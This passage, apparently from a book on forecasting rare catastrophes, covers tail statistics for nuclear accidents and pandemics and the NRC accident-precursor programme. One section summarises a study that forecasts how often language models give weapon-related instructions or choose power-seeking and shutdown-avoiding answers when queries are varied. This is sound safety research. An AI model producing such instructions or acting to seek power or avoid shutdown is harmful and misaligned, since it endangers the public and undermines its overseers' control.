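The exponent α sets how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. Each tenfold increase in size divides the number of events above that size by 10^α. Suppose 1,000 accidents each cost more than $20 million. With an exponent of 2, ten of them would cost more than $200 million, and almost certainly none would cost more than $20 billion. With an exponent of 0.55, about 280 would cost more than $200 million and about 22 would cost more than $20 billion.

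A low exponent therefore means a heavy tail, in which a few extreme events account for much of the total harm. If the exponent is 1 or less, the formula gives no finite average. The average of the recorded events keeps rising as the record grows, because occasionally a new event causes more harm than most of the earlier ones combined.

Analysts usually fit the tail with the peaks-over-threshold method:

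1. Choose a threshold u, high enough that only large events exceed it.
2. Subtract u from the size of each event above it.
3. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution to these excesses. It has a scale β and a shape ξ, and the chance that an event above u also exceeds x is (1 + ξ(x − u)/β)^(−1/ξ).
4. Multiply that chance by the yearly number of events above u. The result is the yearly rate of events larger than x.

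Step 3 relies on a theorem that, for a wide range of distributions, the excesses over a high enough threshold approximately follow this one family of curves. The analyst therefore doesn't need to know how the smaller events behave. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and its exponent is 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the tail falls off exponentially, and if ξ is negative, there is a maximum possible size.

A high threshold leaves few events to fit, and so does a related method that uses only the largest value in each year. Thomas and colleagues applied this method to deaths from pneumonia and influenza in France, taking the worst eight weeks in each of 32 years. They estimated ξ at 0.004, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.36 to 0.37. Three decades of national death records were therefore consistent with both a ceiling on how bad a season could get (negative ξ) and a heavy tail (positive ξ).

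### The cost of nuclear accidents

Only a handful of core melts have occurred, but there have been many more costly nuclear accidents. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, compiled 174 accidents at nuclear facilities between 1946 and 2014. They estimated the cost of each in dollars, covering property damage, evacuation, clean-up, lost output and $6 million for every death. They then fitted a Pareto distribution to the 59 accidents since 1980 that cost more than $20 million, and found an exponent of about 0.55.

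The Fukushima disaster, the most expensive on the list, cost about $166 billion. The chance that an accident costing more than $20 million reaches that level is

(20/166,089)^0.55 ≈ 0.007

or about 1 in 140. Earlier studies with fewer accidents had found exponents between 0.6 and 0.8. With an exponent of 0.7, the chance is 0.002, or about 1 in 550. A difference in the exponent that would be hard to see on a graph of the data changes the answer by a factor of four.

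Some of this uncertainty would remain even if the Pareto distribution were exactly right. The standard error of the exponent is roughly α/√n, or 0.07 for 59 accidents. The 95 percent interval is then about 0.41 to 0.69, and the chance of reaching Fukushima's cost is 2.5 percent at the lower exponent and 0.2 percent at the higher one.

One could object that the fit includes Fukushima, so it is no surprise that the curve allows for it. This turns out to matter little. The usual estimate of the exponent is

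α ≈ n / Σ ln(xᵢ/u)

where the sum covers all n accidents. Because each accident enters through its logarithm, removing Fukushima raises the exponent only from 0.55 to about 0.59. The chance of a loss that large is then still about 1 in 200. The world has roughly one accident a year above $20 million, so an analyst without Fukushima in the data would have expected such a loss about once in two centuries. That is a rough figure, but it would have been a far better warning than the manufacturers' estimates of one core melt in millions of reactor-years.

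Wheatley and colleagues give a more alarming forecast, a 50 percent chance of a loss at least as large as Fukushima's within 50 years. This assumes the highest accident rate they consider plausible and, for the largest accidents, a tail even heavier than the plain Pareto curve's. With their lowest rate and the plain Pareto curve, the chance reaches 50 percent after about 130 years. They acknowledge that the uncertainty is tremendous.

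The average yearly loss is even harder to estimate. With an exponent below 1, it depends on the largest loss the analyst assumes is possible. If no accident can cost more than Fukushima, the average is about $1.5 billion a year. If the limit is ten times higher, the average is about $5.4 billion, and if it is a hundred times higher, about $20 billion. The data don't show where the limit is, so an economist who wants to compare the cost of nuclear accidents with the cost of preventing them has to base the limit on something else.

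### Smaller typical losses and a heavier tail

The accidents before 1980 follow a different curve. Wheatley and colleagues found that the median loss among accidents costing more than $20 million fell from $283 million to $77 million around that time. Yet the tail became heavier. Eleven of the 44 accidents before 1980 cost at least $1.3 billion, but none reached $10 billion. Only four of the 59 accidents since then cost at least $1.3 billion, but three of those cost more than $10 billion: Fukushima, Chernobyl and a 1995 accident at Tsuruga in Japan.

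They suggest that the reforms after Three Mile Island suppressed moderate accidents without preventing extreme ones, and may even have made extreme ones more common. Better reporting of small accidents could also explain part of the fall in the median. The heavier tail depends on three accidents, so it is weak evidence that safety measures made disasters worse. It better supports the weaker conclusion that a large improvement in the typical accident did not bring a matching improvement in the worst ones.

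The largest accidents may not come from the same distribution as smaller ones. Sornette had earlier introduced the term "dragon-king" for this kind of extreme event, which usually arises because some process amplifies it. A reactor accident might become a dragon-king if one failure sets off others until the operators lose control.

Wheatley and colleagues looked for dragon-kings in the amount of radiation released, measured on a logarithmic scale like the one for earthquakes. Most releases fit a Pareto distribution, but Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Fukushima and the 1957 Kyshtym accident in the Soviet Union form a cluster far above the rest. The curve fitted to the smaller releases implies that about one of the 15 releases above magnitude 3.5 should have been at least as large as Kyshtym, but four were. A model that treated those four as a separate group fitted significantly better (p =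 0.04).

The evidence is weaker for costs. The p-value for the three most expensive accidents was about 0.1, and the points still lie close to a straight line on the usual graph. Which accidents count as extreme also depends on the measure. Three Mile Island scores almost as high as Chernobyl for radiation but cost less than a tenth as much. Still, if dragon-kings exist, a curve fitted to smaller events will underestimate the largest ones, however much data it is fitted to.

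### Heinrich's ratio

Safety managers used a cruder form of extrapolation long before these studies. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, proposed in 1931 that for every accident that causes a major injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 300 cause none. Many managers concluded that reducing minor accidents would reduce major ones in proportion.

The ratio of large to small accidents in nuclear power changed around 1980, in opposite directions depending on whether "large" means $1 billion or $10 billion. Extrapolating from a fixed ratio is easy because it doesn't require estimating an exponent. But applying the earlier ratio to later accidents would have overestimated the number of large accidents under one definition and underestimated it under the other.

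In March 2005, workers at a Texas City refinery owned by the oil company BP overfilled a distillation tower with flammable liquid, and the resulting explosion killed 15 people. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign that its processes were safe. Injury rates mostly reflect slips, falls and cuts, which a company can reduce with handrails and gloves without making a tower any less likely to overflow.

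Heinrich's own claim concerned accidents of the same kind, which makes it more plausible than the broader claim managers took from it. The same fall from a ladder may cause a bruise or a broken neck, so fewer falls should mean fewer of both. Even then, the ratio has to come from data on ladder falls, and there is no reason to expect it to be 1 to 29 to 300.

### Pandemics

Epidemics have killed anywhere from a handful of people to more than 100 million. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) collected data on 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median death toll was 76,000 and the average was 4.9 million. From the 25 epidemics that killed more than 200,000 people, they estimated ξ at 1.62, equivalent to an exponent of about 0.62.

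An exponent that low implies an infinite average, which is impossible because a disease can't kill more people than there are. Cirillo and Taleb therefore rescaled the death tolls so that the world's population corresponds to infinity, fitted the curve, and converted back. For epidemics above the threshold, this gave an average of 20.1 million deaths, compared with 13.9 million in the raw data. They also tested whether unreliable historical records could explain the heavy tail. It stayed heavy in 10,000 copies of the data with each death toll altered at random by up to 20 percent, and in another 10,000 with up to seven epidemics removed.

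These checks can't show that the curve has the right shape beyond the data. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, fitted the same 72 epidemics with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the death tolls follow a bell curve. Its tail eventually falls faster than any Pareto tail. The log-normal and power-law fits were very close over the range of the data, but they diverge beyond it. On Corral's fitted values, an epidemic that has killed 1,000 people has about a 1 in 400 chance of killing more than a billion under the log-normal, and about 1 in 60 under the power law.

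*Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020) took this further by simulating samples from a log-normal distribution. These samples reproduced all the signs of a heavy tail that Cirillo and Taleb had relied on, so the paper concludes that the evidence for one is insufficient. It concedes that a cautious risk manager might choose the power law anyway. That choice is reasonable, but it depends on which error would be worse, and the data on the 72 epidemics don't show that.

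The choice of data also matters. Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, measured an epidemic's intensity as deaths per year divided by the world's population. They used epidemics from 1600 to 1945, before modern vaccines and treatments could cut many of them short. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) used mostly national outbreaks from recent decades.

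| Source | Events | Measure of size | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cirillo and Taleb | 72 epidemics since 429 BC | Deaths | 0.62 |
| Marani and colleagues | 182 epidemics with known deaths, 1600–1945 | Deaths per head per year | 0.71 |
| *Multiple Outlier Detection* | 507 outbreaks with over 50 deaths, 1960–2015 | Deaths | 1.05 |

An event 1,000 times larger is 72 times rarer with an exponent of 0.62, and about 1,400 times rarer with an exponent of 1.05. Modern sanitation and antibiotics may account for some of the difference. The recent data also include almost no pandemics, which may explain some of it too and is a serious drawback when extrapolating to a pandemic.

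Marani and colleagues assumed that the distribution of epidemic intensities has stayed the same for four centuries, but let the number of epidemics per year change, because it had varied ninefold. Using the rate from 2000 to 2019, they estimated that an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza should occur about once in 880 years, and one as intense as COVID-19 about once in 129 years. Assuming that COVID-19 would have killed eight times as many people without lockdowns and other measures, they estimated a 17 percent chance of experiencing an epidemic that intense in a 100-year life.

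These are corrected figures. The paper by Marani and colleagues originally gave 400 years, 59 years and 38 percent. The page for their data, *A Global Epidemics Dataset (1500-2020)* (2021), attributes the revision to an error in the code, and the journal published a correction in 2023. The curve, with its exponent of 0.71, did not change. The original estimates overstated the risk by a factor of more than two, and nobody could have found the error by waiting to see whether they came true.

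Researchers can also fill the gap in the record by simulating the missing events. Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues, in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, modelled how diseases jump from animals to people and spread through travel, and how governments respond. They simulated the coming year 100,000 times. Respiratory epidemics and pandemics killed an average of 2.5 million people a year in these simulations, but in nine years out of ten the death toll was below about 1,400. Events that each killed more than 50 million people made up 1.4 percent of all events but caused 68 percent of all deaths.

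Madhav and colleagues point out that if most of the harm comes from very rare events, most short records will contain none of them, so the fitted tail will usually be too light. They fitted curves to outbreaks of animal-borne diseases up to 1995, 2010 and 2020, and the tail grew longer with each later cutoff. They think larger samples and a real increase in severity both contributed.

Simulations have their own assumptions, and their results differ from those of the fitted curves. Madhav and colleagues put the chance of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 at 2 to 3 percent a year, or once in 33 to 50 years. Marani and colleagues put it at once in 129 years, but they measured intensity rather than total deaths. For influenza alone, Madhav and colleagues estimate 1.6 million deaths a year. *Pandemic risk* (Fan, Jamison and Summers, 2017) had estimated 720,000 from a curve fitted to historical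 pandemics and earlier modelling.

These estimates differ by a factor of two to four, which is a large disagreement in most sciences but much smaller than the spread in the nuclear estimates of the 1960s. They are close enough to guide some decisions. All of them imply that governments should prepare for another pandemic on the scale of COVID-19, and a budget for doing so need not depend on which estimate is right.

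### Rare behaviour in language models

AI developers face a similar problem before they release a model. They may test it on a few thousand queries, but users will send billions. The tests will probably miss a dangerous response that occurs once in a million queries, even though users will almost certainly encounter it.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly from the AI company Anthropic, presents a way to get more information from each test. A model's answers vary, so a query that it refuses once may produce the unwanted behaviour on another attempt. The paper calls the chance of this happening on any one attempt the query's elicitation probability. Even if every test query fails to produce the behaviour, their elicitation probabilities can be measured, and some are higher than others. The method uses these probabilities in place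 of the smaller accidents.

The method extrapolates from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set. Jones and colleagues found that the logarithm of the highest probability usually shrinks by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in queries. Suppose the most effective of 100 queries works once in 10⁸ attempts, and the most effective of 1,000 works once in 10⁴. The exponent has halved, so the forecast is once in 10² for 10,000 queries and once in 10 for 100,000.

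To test this, they had a model write 100,000 queries asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast what would happen in sets of 10,000 to 90,000, then compared the forecasts with the actual results. For most of these tests, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because a computer can calculate that without generating thousands of answers.

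The forecast for the most effective query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the errors must have been very large. A log-normal curve fitted to all the test queries did worse, with an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the new method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they would lead a developer to release a model with false confidence.

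The gap was wider for a second task, forecasting how many queries would produce a key piece of harmful information more often than a set rate. Few or no queries in the test set had done so. The new method was wrong by about 0.8 orders of magnitude on average, and the log-normal by 3 to 4. The two curves differ only modestly for the single most effective query, but the error grows when an analyst works backwards from a probability to a frequency.

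Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller and more realistic test, sampling whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checking them for a key ingredient or term. In 75 percent of cases, the method correctly forecast whether any query would elicit that ingredient or term more than half the time. In another experiment, they varied the instructions that gave a model a role, such as medical or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. When no instructions in the test set had yet produced a bad choice, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, the error rose to 0.14.

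This is better evidence for extrapolation than studies of reactors and pandemics can provide, because the team could check its extrapolations against a larger sample. But the checks covered an increase in scale of at most three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion in use is an increase of six orders of magnitude. The pattern may continue over that range, as Jones and colleagues expect, but they have not shown that it does.

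They also drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source. Real attackers change their approach when one fails, and a new kind of attack could work even if the old kind never would have. To use the method, the developer has to know which behaviour to look for. The method also forecasts only what a model will write, which is just one step towards a catastrophe. Even if it correctly forecasts that somebody will obtain instructions for a weapon, the instructions may not work, or that person may not be able to follow them.

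### When extrapolation is valid

The first condition is that the same mechanism produces both the small events and the large ones. Thomas and colleagues state that their curve for seasonal influenza can't predict deaths from an H5N1 bird flu pandemic, because the two differ in nature. Madhav and colleagues left laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks out of their simulations, since those would need models of laboratories and terrorists. Similarly, a curve fitted to losses from AI-assisted fraud might help an analyst estimate how large the next fraud could be, but not how much harm an engineered disease could do.

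Conditions also have to be stable, or the analyst has to know how they are changing. A change in the number of events is fairly easy to detect and correct for, as Marani and colleagues did with epidemics, but a change in the tail is much harder to detect because it affects only the rarest events. Wheatley and colleagues described the tail after 1980 using 59 accidents over 34 years. AI developers replace their models within months, so a curve fitted to one model's failures may be out of date before there are enough large failures to test it.

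Finally, the record has to be complete above the threshold. Unreported small accidents can, unexpectedly, lead analysts to overestimate the rate of large ones. Suppose the true exponent for nuclear accidents is 0.55, but half of those costing between $20 million and $200 million go unreported. Large accidents then make up a bigger share of the record. An analyst who estimates the exponent from the share above $200 million will get about 0.36, and will overestimate the yearly rate of Fukushima-sized losses nearly fourfold. As reporting of small accidents improves, the estimated rate will fall, and the technology will seem to be getting safer even if it hasn't changed.

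## Precursor counting in nuclear power

A pump that fails during a routine test costs almost nothing to repair, so the failure doesn't appear in a list of costly accidents. But if the pump was the last backup, its failure may have left the reactor one fault away from core damage. Precursor counting uses such events, and it requires analysts to know what else would have had to go wrong to cause core damage.

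The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has scored precursor events since 1979 in its Accident Sequence Precursor Program. This is the most developed attempt to put the precursor reply into practice.

### The warning at Davis-Besse

The 1975 Reactor Safety Study was a probabilistic risk assessment that worked forwards from imagined faults. The NRC asked a group of experts, the Lewis Committee, to evaluate it. According to *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004), the committee recommended in 1978 that the NRC make more use of operating data. It wanted analysts to apply the study's methods to "potentially significant (accident) sequences, and precursors, as they occur".

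One such precursor occurred at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio on 24 September 1977. A false signal shut a valve that supplied water to a steam generator, which carries heat away from the reactor. A relief valve on the reactor's cooling system opened nine times and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. The operators isolated the relief valve, and the core was not damaged. Eighteen months later, on 28 March 1979, Three Mile Island also lost the water supply to its steam generators and had a relief valve stick open. The operators there misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the core melted.

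The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) puts the chance that the Davis-Besse event would have led to core damage at about 1 in 1,000, the lowest score the programme counts as significant. More than twenty events from before the 1979 Three Mile Island accident score higher, including one at the same plant eleven months earlier that involved different valves. Someone working down such a list in early 1979 would have reached Davis-Besse, the event most like the coming accident, rather late. The score may still be right, since most events that begin this way could end harmlessly. But a list of scores is better suited to estimating the overall danger to a fleet of reactors than to predicting which accident will come next.

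The programme began in the summer of 1979. Sattison calls the timing unfortunate, because the urgency after Three Mile Island narrowed the work to a search for similar near misses. Analysts ranked events by how close they had come to core damage but neglected to rank them by how often each type occurred, which would also have been useful.

### From an event report to a rate

The method has five steps.

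1. Plant owners report equipment failures and abnormal events to the NRC, as the law requires.
2. Engineers read the reports and discard events that could not have formed part of a path to core damage.
3. They place each remaining event on an event tree.
4. They calculate the conditional probability of core damage, given what had already happened.
5. They add up these probabilities and divide by the number of reactor-years.

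An event tree is a diagram that starts with an initiating event, such as the loss of electricity from outside the plant. It branches at each safety function that should respond, with one branch for success and another for failure. Some paths end with a safe reactor and others with a damaged core. The first precursor study used standard trees for four initiating events: loss of the main feedwater supply, loss of outside power, a small leak of reactor coolant and a break in a steam line. Its analysts drew special trees for events that didn't fit the standard ones.

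To score an event, analysts treat whatever happened as certain and assign probabilities to the rest. If outside power failed and one generator didn't start, both failures have a probability of 1, and the score depends on the remaining generator and the crew. If a pump was broken but wasn't needed, analysts estimate the chance that an initiating event would have occurred before somebody repaired it. When a routine test revealed the fault, the first study assumed that the pump had been broken for half the time since the previous test. It also assumed a 90 percent chance that a repair would succeed if operators could quickly fix the fault from the control room, and a 50 percent chance if somebody had to go to the equipment.

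For precursors with conditional probabilities p₁ to pₙ, observed over T reactor-years, the estimate is

rate of core damage ≈ (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / T

This is the earlier precursor calculation in another form. The rate of precursors is n/T, and multiplying it by the average conditional probability gives the same result.

In the following example, every event and number is invented. A fleet operates for 200 reactor-years (invented) and reports three precursors.

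| Precursor (invented) | What else would have had to go wrong (invented probabilities) | Conditional probability (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| A storm cuts outside power and one of two generators fails | The other generator fails (1 in 20) and the crew can't restore power in time (1 in 5) | 0.01 |
| A test finds a backup pump broken | The main supply fails before the repair (1 in 25) and the other backup fails (1 in 100) | 0.0004 |
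| A fire disables most of the cooling controls | The crew can't find another way to supply water (1 in 10) | 0.1 |

The invented probabilities add up to 0.1104, so the estimated rate is 5.5 per 10,000 reactor-years. The fire accounts for 91 percent of that rate. If another analyst put the crew's chance of failure in the fire at 1 in 100 (also invented), the estimate would fall to about 1 per 10,000. A very similar thing happened with the first real estimate.

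### The first estimate

Minarick and Kukielka, working under contract to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, published the first results in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (1982). Using short abstracts, they selected 529 of about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979 for detailed review, and they classified 169 of those as precursors. Fifty-two of the precursors had at least a 1 in 1,000 conditional probability of leading to severe core damage.

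US reactors had operated for 432 reactor-years over the period. Minarick and Kukielka estimated between 1.7 and 4.5 severe core-damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, and Sattison gives a single figure of 2.3. The Reactor Safety Study had estimated about 0.05 per 1,000, which is 46 times lower than Sattison's figure. The estimates are not fully comparable, because the Reactor Safety Study estimated how often cores would melt, and severe core damage is a somewhat broader category.

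The total was higher mainly because of a handful of events in which several things had gone wrong together. Differences in individual failure rates mattered less. Most of the rates drawn from the event reports were within a factor of ten of those in the Reactor Safety Study, and both studies expected a plant to lose outside power about once in 25 years.

The largest of these was Three Mile Island. The study gave it a conditional probability of 1, although an accident that has already happened is not really a precursor. Basin, Erdmann and colleagues pointed out in *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497* (1983) that one accident in 432 reactor-years is already a rate of about 2.3 per 1,000. This matches the single figure Sattison gives.

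The upper estimate of 4.5 per 1,000 corresponds to a sum of 1.94. Three Mile Island contributes 1.0 of this, a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama 0.4, and a 1978 instrument failure at Rancho Seco in California 0.25. The other precursors together contribute about 0.3. The lower estimate of 1.7 per 1,000 corrects for events that the study counted more than once. It is below the rate from Three Mile Island alone, so the correction seems to have reduced even the contribution of an accident that certainly happened.

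A fairer test of precursor counting leaves out Three Mile Island. The remaining probabilities add up to 0.94, which gives 2.2 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, or about one every 460 reactor-years. That figure would have been an excellent warning if an analyst had reached it in early 1979, since the accident came after roughly 400 reactor-years. But the actual analysts scored the precursors after the accident, when they knew how badly such events could end. More than two-thirds of the 0.94 came from Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco, whose scores the nuclear industry soon disputed.

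### The dispute over the scores

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, rescored the significant precursors. It gave lower scores to all but one of the events it re-examined, and classified 14 of the 52 as not significant. Basin and colleagues compared the two sets of scores. They worked for the same company as Minarick and Kukielka, so they were not fully independent, but they accepted several of the criticisms.

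The Browns Ferry fire is a case where the scores diverged. On 22 March 1975, an engineer used a candle to look for air leaks around cables passing through a wall, and the cables caught fire. One reactor lost all its emergency core cooling systems. Its operators opened relief valves to lower the pressure so that ordinary low-pressure pumps could supply water. Fire damage later closed the valves, and the operators took nearly four hours to regain control of them. A small pump supplied water throughout that time, and the water level stayed at least 1.22 metres above the fuel, compared with a normal 5.08 metres.

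Both groups used comparable event trees but assigned very different chances of failure at the branches.

| Safety function | Chance of failure, Minarick and Kukielka | Chance of failure, industry institute |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying water at high pressure | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| Lowering the pressure | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Supplying water at low pressure | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Conditional probability of core damage | 0.39 | below 0.0036 |

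The institute's result is more than 100 times lower. In its favour, the operators had options they never needed, such as using a pump from the neighbouring reactor or fitting a short piece of pipe, stored nearby, to make another cooling system available. But some of these methods were not standard, and a crew would have had to think of them and carry them out while its controls were failing. Nobody can measure how often crews would succeed, because such a fire has happened only once. The conditional probability therefore depended on judgment in the cases that contributed most to the total.

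The gap was even wider for Rancho Seco. A power failure in the plant's instruments cut off the main feedwater, and the surviving readings falsely indicated that the steam generators had enough water. The operators were slow to open the emergency supply, and a steam generator boiled dry. Minarick and Kukielka put the chance of core damage at 1 in 4 and ranked the event third, while the institute put it below 1 in 2,700 and ranked it sixteenth.

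Without Three Mile Island, the institute's scores add up to about 0.03, a rate of about 7 accidents per 100,000 reactor-years. This is close to the Reactor Safety Study's estimate and about one-thirtieth of the rate from Minarick and Kukielka's scores for the same events. The precursor record had therefore not settled whether reactors were about as safe as the 1975 study estimated or far more dangerous.

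But neither of these sums includes Three Mile Island, so the accident can help decide between them. The chance of at least one core-damage accident in those 432 reactor-years was about 3 percent if the institute's scores were right, and about 61 percent if the higher scores were. The accident favours the higher scores by about 20 to 1. Hindsight may have inflated those scores, which would make this ratio too high, but the accident is still a reason to doubt that all of the industry's much lower scores were correct.

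In a *Board Notification* (Purple, 1982) to the boards considering reactor licences, an NRC official described the study as a contractor's assessment, not the agency's position. He added that changes the NRC had required since the worst events should mitigate about 85 percent of the risk. Three Mile Island, Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco contributed about the same share of the upper estimate.

The NRC's independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards was more critical of the numbers. In its *ACRS Report on the Accident Sequence Precursor Study* (1983), it found that subjective opinion played a considerable role, and it expected large differences to remain even if both groups used the same detailed trees. Neither group had analysed the uncertainty in its results. Double counting might have raised the estimate by a factor of up to three. For example, a broken pump can count as a precursor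 and also raise the assumed failure rate of pumps in every other event.

The committee concluded that "much more work" was needed before the quantitative results could be considered meaningful. It still wanted the programme to continue, partly because the events had exposed weaknesses in existing risk assessments. Few of those assessments dealt well with complicated fires or with operators who took a wrong action rather than failing to take the right one. Basin and colleagues reached a similar view. They considered the ranking of events reasonable but thought the overall rate should be used only to compare one period with another.

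### The estimates after Three Mile Island

The next study, covering 1980 and 1981, found 58 precursors and estimated 1.6 core-damage accidents per 10,000 reactor-years, about one-fourteenth of the earlier estimate of 23 per 10,000. There were 29 precursors a year, compared with 15 a year in the earlier period, when fewer reactors were running. But the later precursors were less serious, which Sattison attributes to more reliable systems, added protection and fewer linked failures.

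Two years of data were too few to confirm an improvement of that size. The estimate fell mostly because nothing like the three largest events happened again. Without those three, the earlier estimate would have been about 7 per 10,000, only about four times the new one. Events that serious had occurred on average once every 144 reactor-years. If about 70 reactors were running in 1980 and 1981, there was about a 38 percent chance of seeing none in those two years even if nothing had improved.

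When a plant reports an event that reveals a weakness, and every similar plant fixes that weakness, the event no longer represents any operating reactor. This is why Basin and colleagues warned against using the estimate to predict the future. Analysts who keep the old events will overstate today's risk, but discarding them leaves less data. Good safety managers make this problem worse because they respond fastest to the events with the highest scores.

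The programme also revised its models repeatedly during the 1980s and 1990s, which makes the trend hard to follow. In the report for 1987 it began to separate events with scores below 1 in a million from the rest, and from 1992 it gave credit for backup equipment and procedures that plant owners had recently added. The number of precursors with a score of at least 1 in 10,000 fell from ten in 1987 to none in 1997. Some of that fall was real improvement, but Sattison considers the changes in method too extensive for the reports to show an overall risk trend.

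Wheatley and colleagues re-examined the question in 2018 with a larger database that covered other countries. They found that the estimated US rate had fallen by two orders of magnitude after Three Mile Island, and attributed the drop to changes that the NRC required. Their results support the claim that US reactors now have fewer than one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years, and perhaps as few as one per 100,000 at plants with excellent safety systems and little exposure to natural hazards.

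They also criticised the score of 1 for Three Mile Island. The relief valve might have closed and prevented the disaster, and analysts who consider how a harmless event could have ended in disaster should also allow for that possibility. Their table therefore shows the major accidents' contributions separately. The figures below are rates per 10,000 reactor-years, with the 10th and 90th percentiles in brackets.

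| Region | Reactor-years | Rate from other precursors | Addition from major accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, whole record | 4,300 | 2.5 (1.4–3.6) | 2.3 (Three Mile Island) |
| United States, since 1980 | 3,440 | 0.6 (0.4–0.8) | None |
| Northern and western Europe, and Canada | 5,500 | 1.1 (0.7–1.5) | None |
| Japan, Korea and India | 2,800 | 1.4 (0.7–2.1) | 12.1 (Fukushima) |
| Eastern Europe, including Russia | 2,300 | 4.8 (3.0–6.1) | 4.3 (Chernobyl) |

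These figures allow a rough check of the method. Multiplying each region's rate from other precursors by its reactor-years, using the whole US record, gives about 3.2 expected core-damage accidents. There were three, or five if each Fukushima reactor counts separately. This is some of the best evidence for the precursor reply, because the estimate leaves out the accidents it is compared with.

The check is not very demanding, because three accidents are consistent with an expected number anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8. Outside the United States, Wheatley and colleagues had to convert each event's severity rating on an international scale into a conditional probability, which they call very imprecise. People also rated many of the events after seeing what a major accident looked like. Still, if every score had been 30 times lower, as the industry institute's were in the first dispute, the expected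 number of accidents would have been only 0.1.

The NRC now uses a separate computer model for each plant. For broken equipment, analysts calculate how much the fault increased the probability of core damage while it lasted, and an increase of at least 1 in a million makes the event a precursor. They also look for faults that overlapped. If a reactor shuts down without trouble, but a test 20 days later shows that an emergency pump would not have worked if needed during the shutdown, then the shutdown was more dangerous than it seemed, and analysts can rescore it.

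The programme reviewed 165 event reports for 2024 and found ten precursors (Hunter, 2025, *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*). The 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024 are the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. Two of them, both losses of outside power, account for about 65 percent of the decade's total precursor risk, so the estimate of a very low rate still depends heavily on how analysts score a few events. The total risk showed no significant trend over the decade, but failures of emergency diesel generators caused 16 precursors in the last three years, which ties the record for a three-year period.

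### What the method depends on

Precursor counting depends on compulsory reporting, because precursors usually do no visible harm and outsiders wouldn't otherwise learn of them. The NRC permanently stations inspectors at every US plant, and owners face severe penalties for hiding an event. Sattison calls compliance "virtually absolute". Even so, the first study estimated that it had missed at least 10 percent of significant events because the abstracts it screened were so brief. Owners also don't usually have to report the failure of one part of a system if a duplicate still works, although two such failures in different systems could be dangerous together. One of the ten precursors in 2024 was identified from an inspection finding and had no event report. Sattison identifies commercial secrecy and fear of the consequences as the main barriers to honest disclosure, and an industry without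 inspectors or penalties would have to overcome both.

**Known accident sequences.** Analysts can score an event only if they can describe how it might have led to a catastrophe. Wheatley and colleagues report that the NRC's models did not capture 30 percent of the US precursors of non-negligible significance between 2000 and 2010. This is partly a benefit of the programme, because real events revealed gaps that analysts could then fill. But these gaps remained after a quarter of a century of modelling, and reactors were among the most thoroughly modelled machines in the world. The 30 percent also includes only gaps that some event had exposed, so it doesn't measure the risk from sequences that have produced no precursors yet.

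Natural hazards are a large part of this problem. The NRC did not finish adding earthquakes to its plant models until December 2017, and it added high winds in 2020. As of July 2024, most models still omitted fires and floods that start inside the plant, although the fire at Browns Ferry has the highest score of any US precursor. Analysts assess the omitted hazards separately, often without calculating an exact number.

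The 2011 Fukushima accident had an external cause, a tsunami. The rate from other precursors in Japan, Korea and India implies about a one in three chance of at least one accident in the region's 2,800 reactor-years, so the accident is consistent with that rate. But the count is made up mostly of equipment failures and lost power lines, which happen often enough to leave a record. It gives little information about a tsunami large enough to flood a plant, which may come only once in many generations. The same tsunami flooded the nearby Fukushima Daini plant, where one of four outside power lines survived and skilled operators prevented core damage. The scores that Wheatley and colleagues used imply that each of Daini's four reactors had about a 1 in 10 chance of core damage. These were real precursors, but they occurred on the same day as the catastrophe, too late to serve as a warning.

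No single reactor has enough precursors for a useful estimate, so analysts combine the records of many similar plants. According to Sattison, a model that is too specific leaves too little data, but one that is too general reveals little about any plant. The first study found no clear difference between manufacturers or types of reactor, which supports combining their records, although 52 significant events may be too few to reveal a difference. Individual plants can still be far from average. Davis-Besse, for example, appears seven times on the NRC's list of significant precursors, most recently in 2002.

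Safety barriers in a reactor may not be independent, because equipment can share a weakness, just as separately written versions of a program can. At Turkey Point in Florida in 1973, none of the three emergency feedwater pumps started automatically, because workers had not installed fuses in the control circuits. At Kewaunee in Wisconsin in 1975, resin beads from the water treatment system clogged the strainers of all three of that plant's emergency feedwater pumps.

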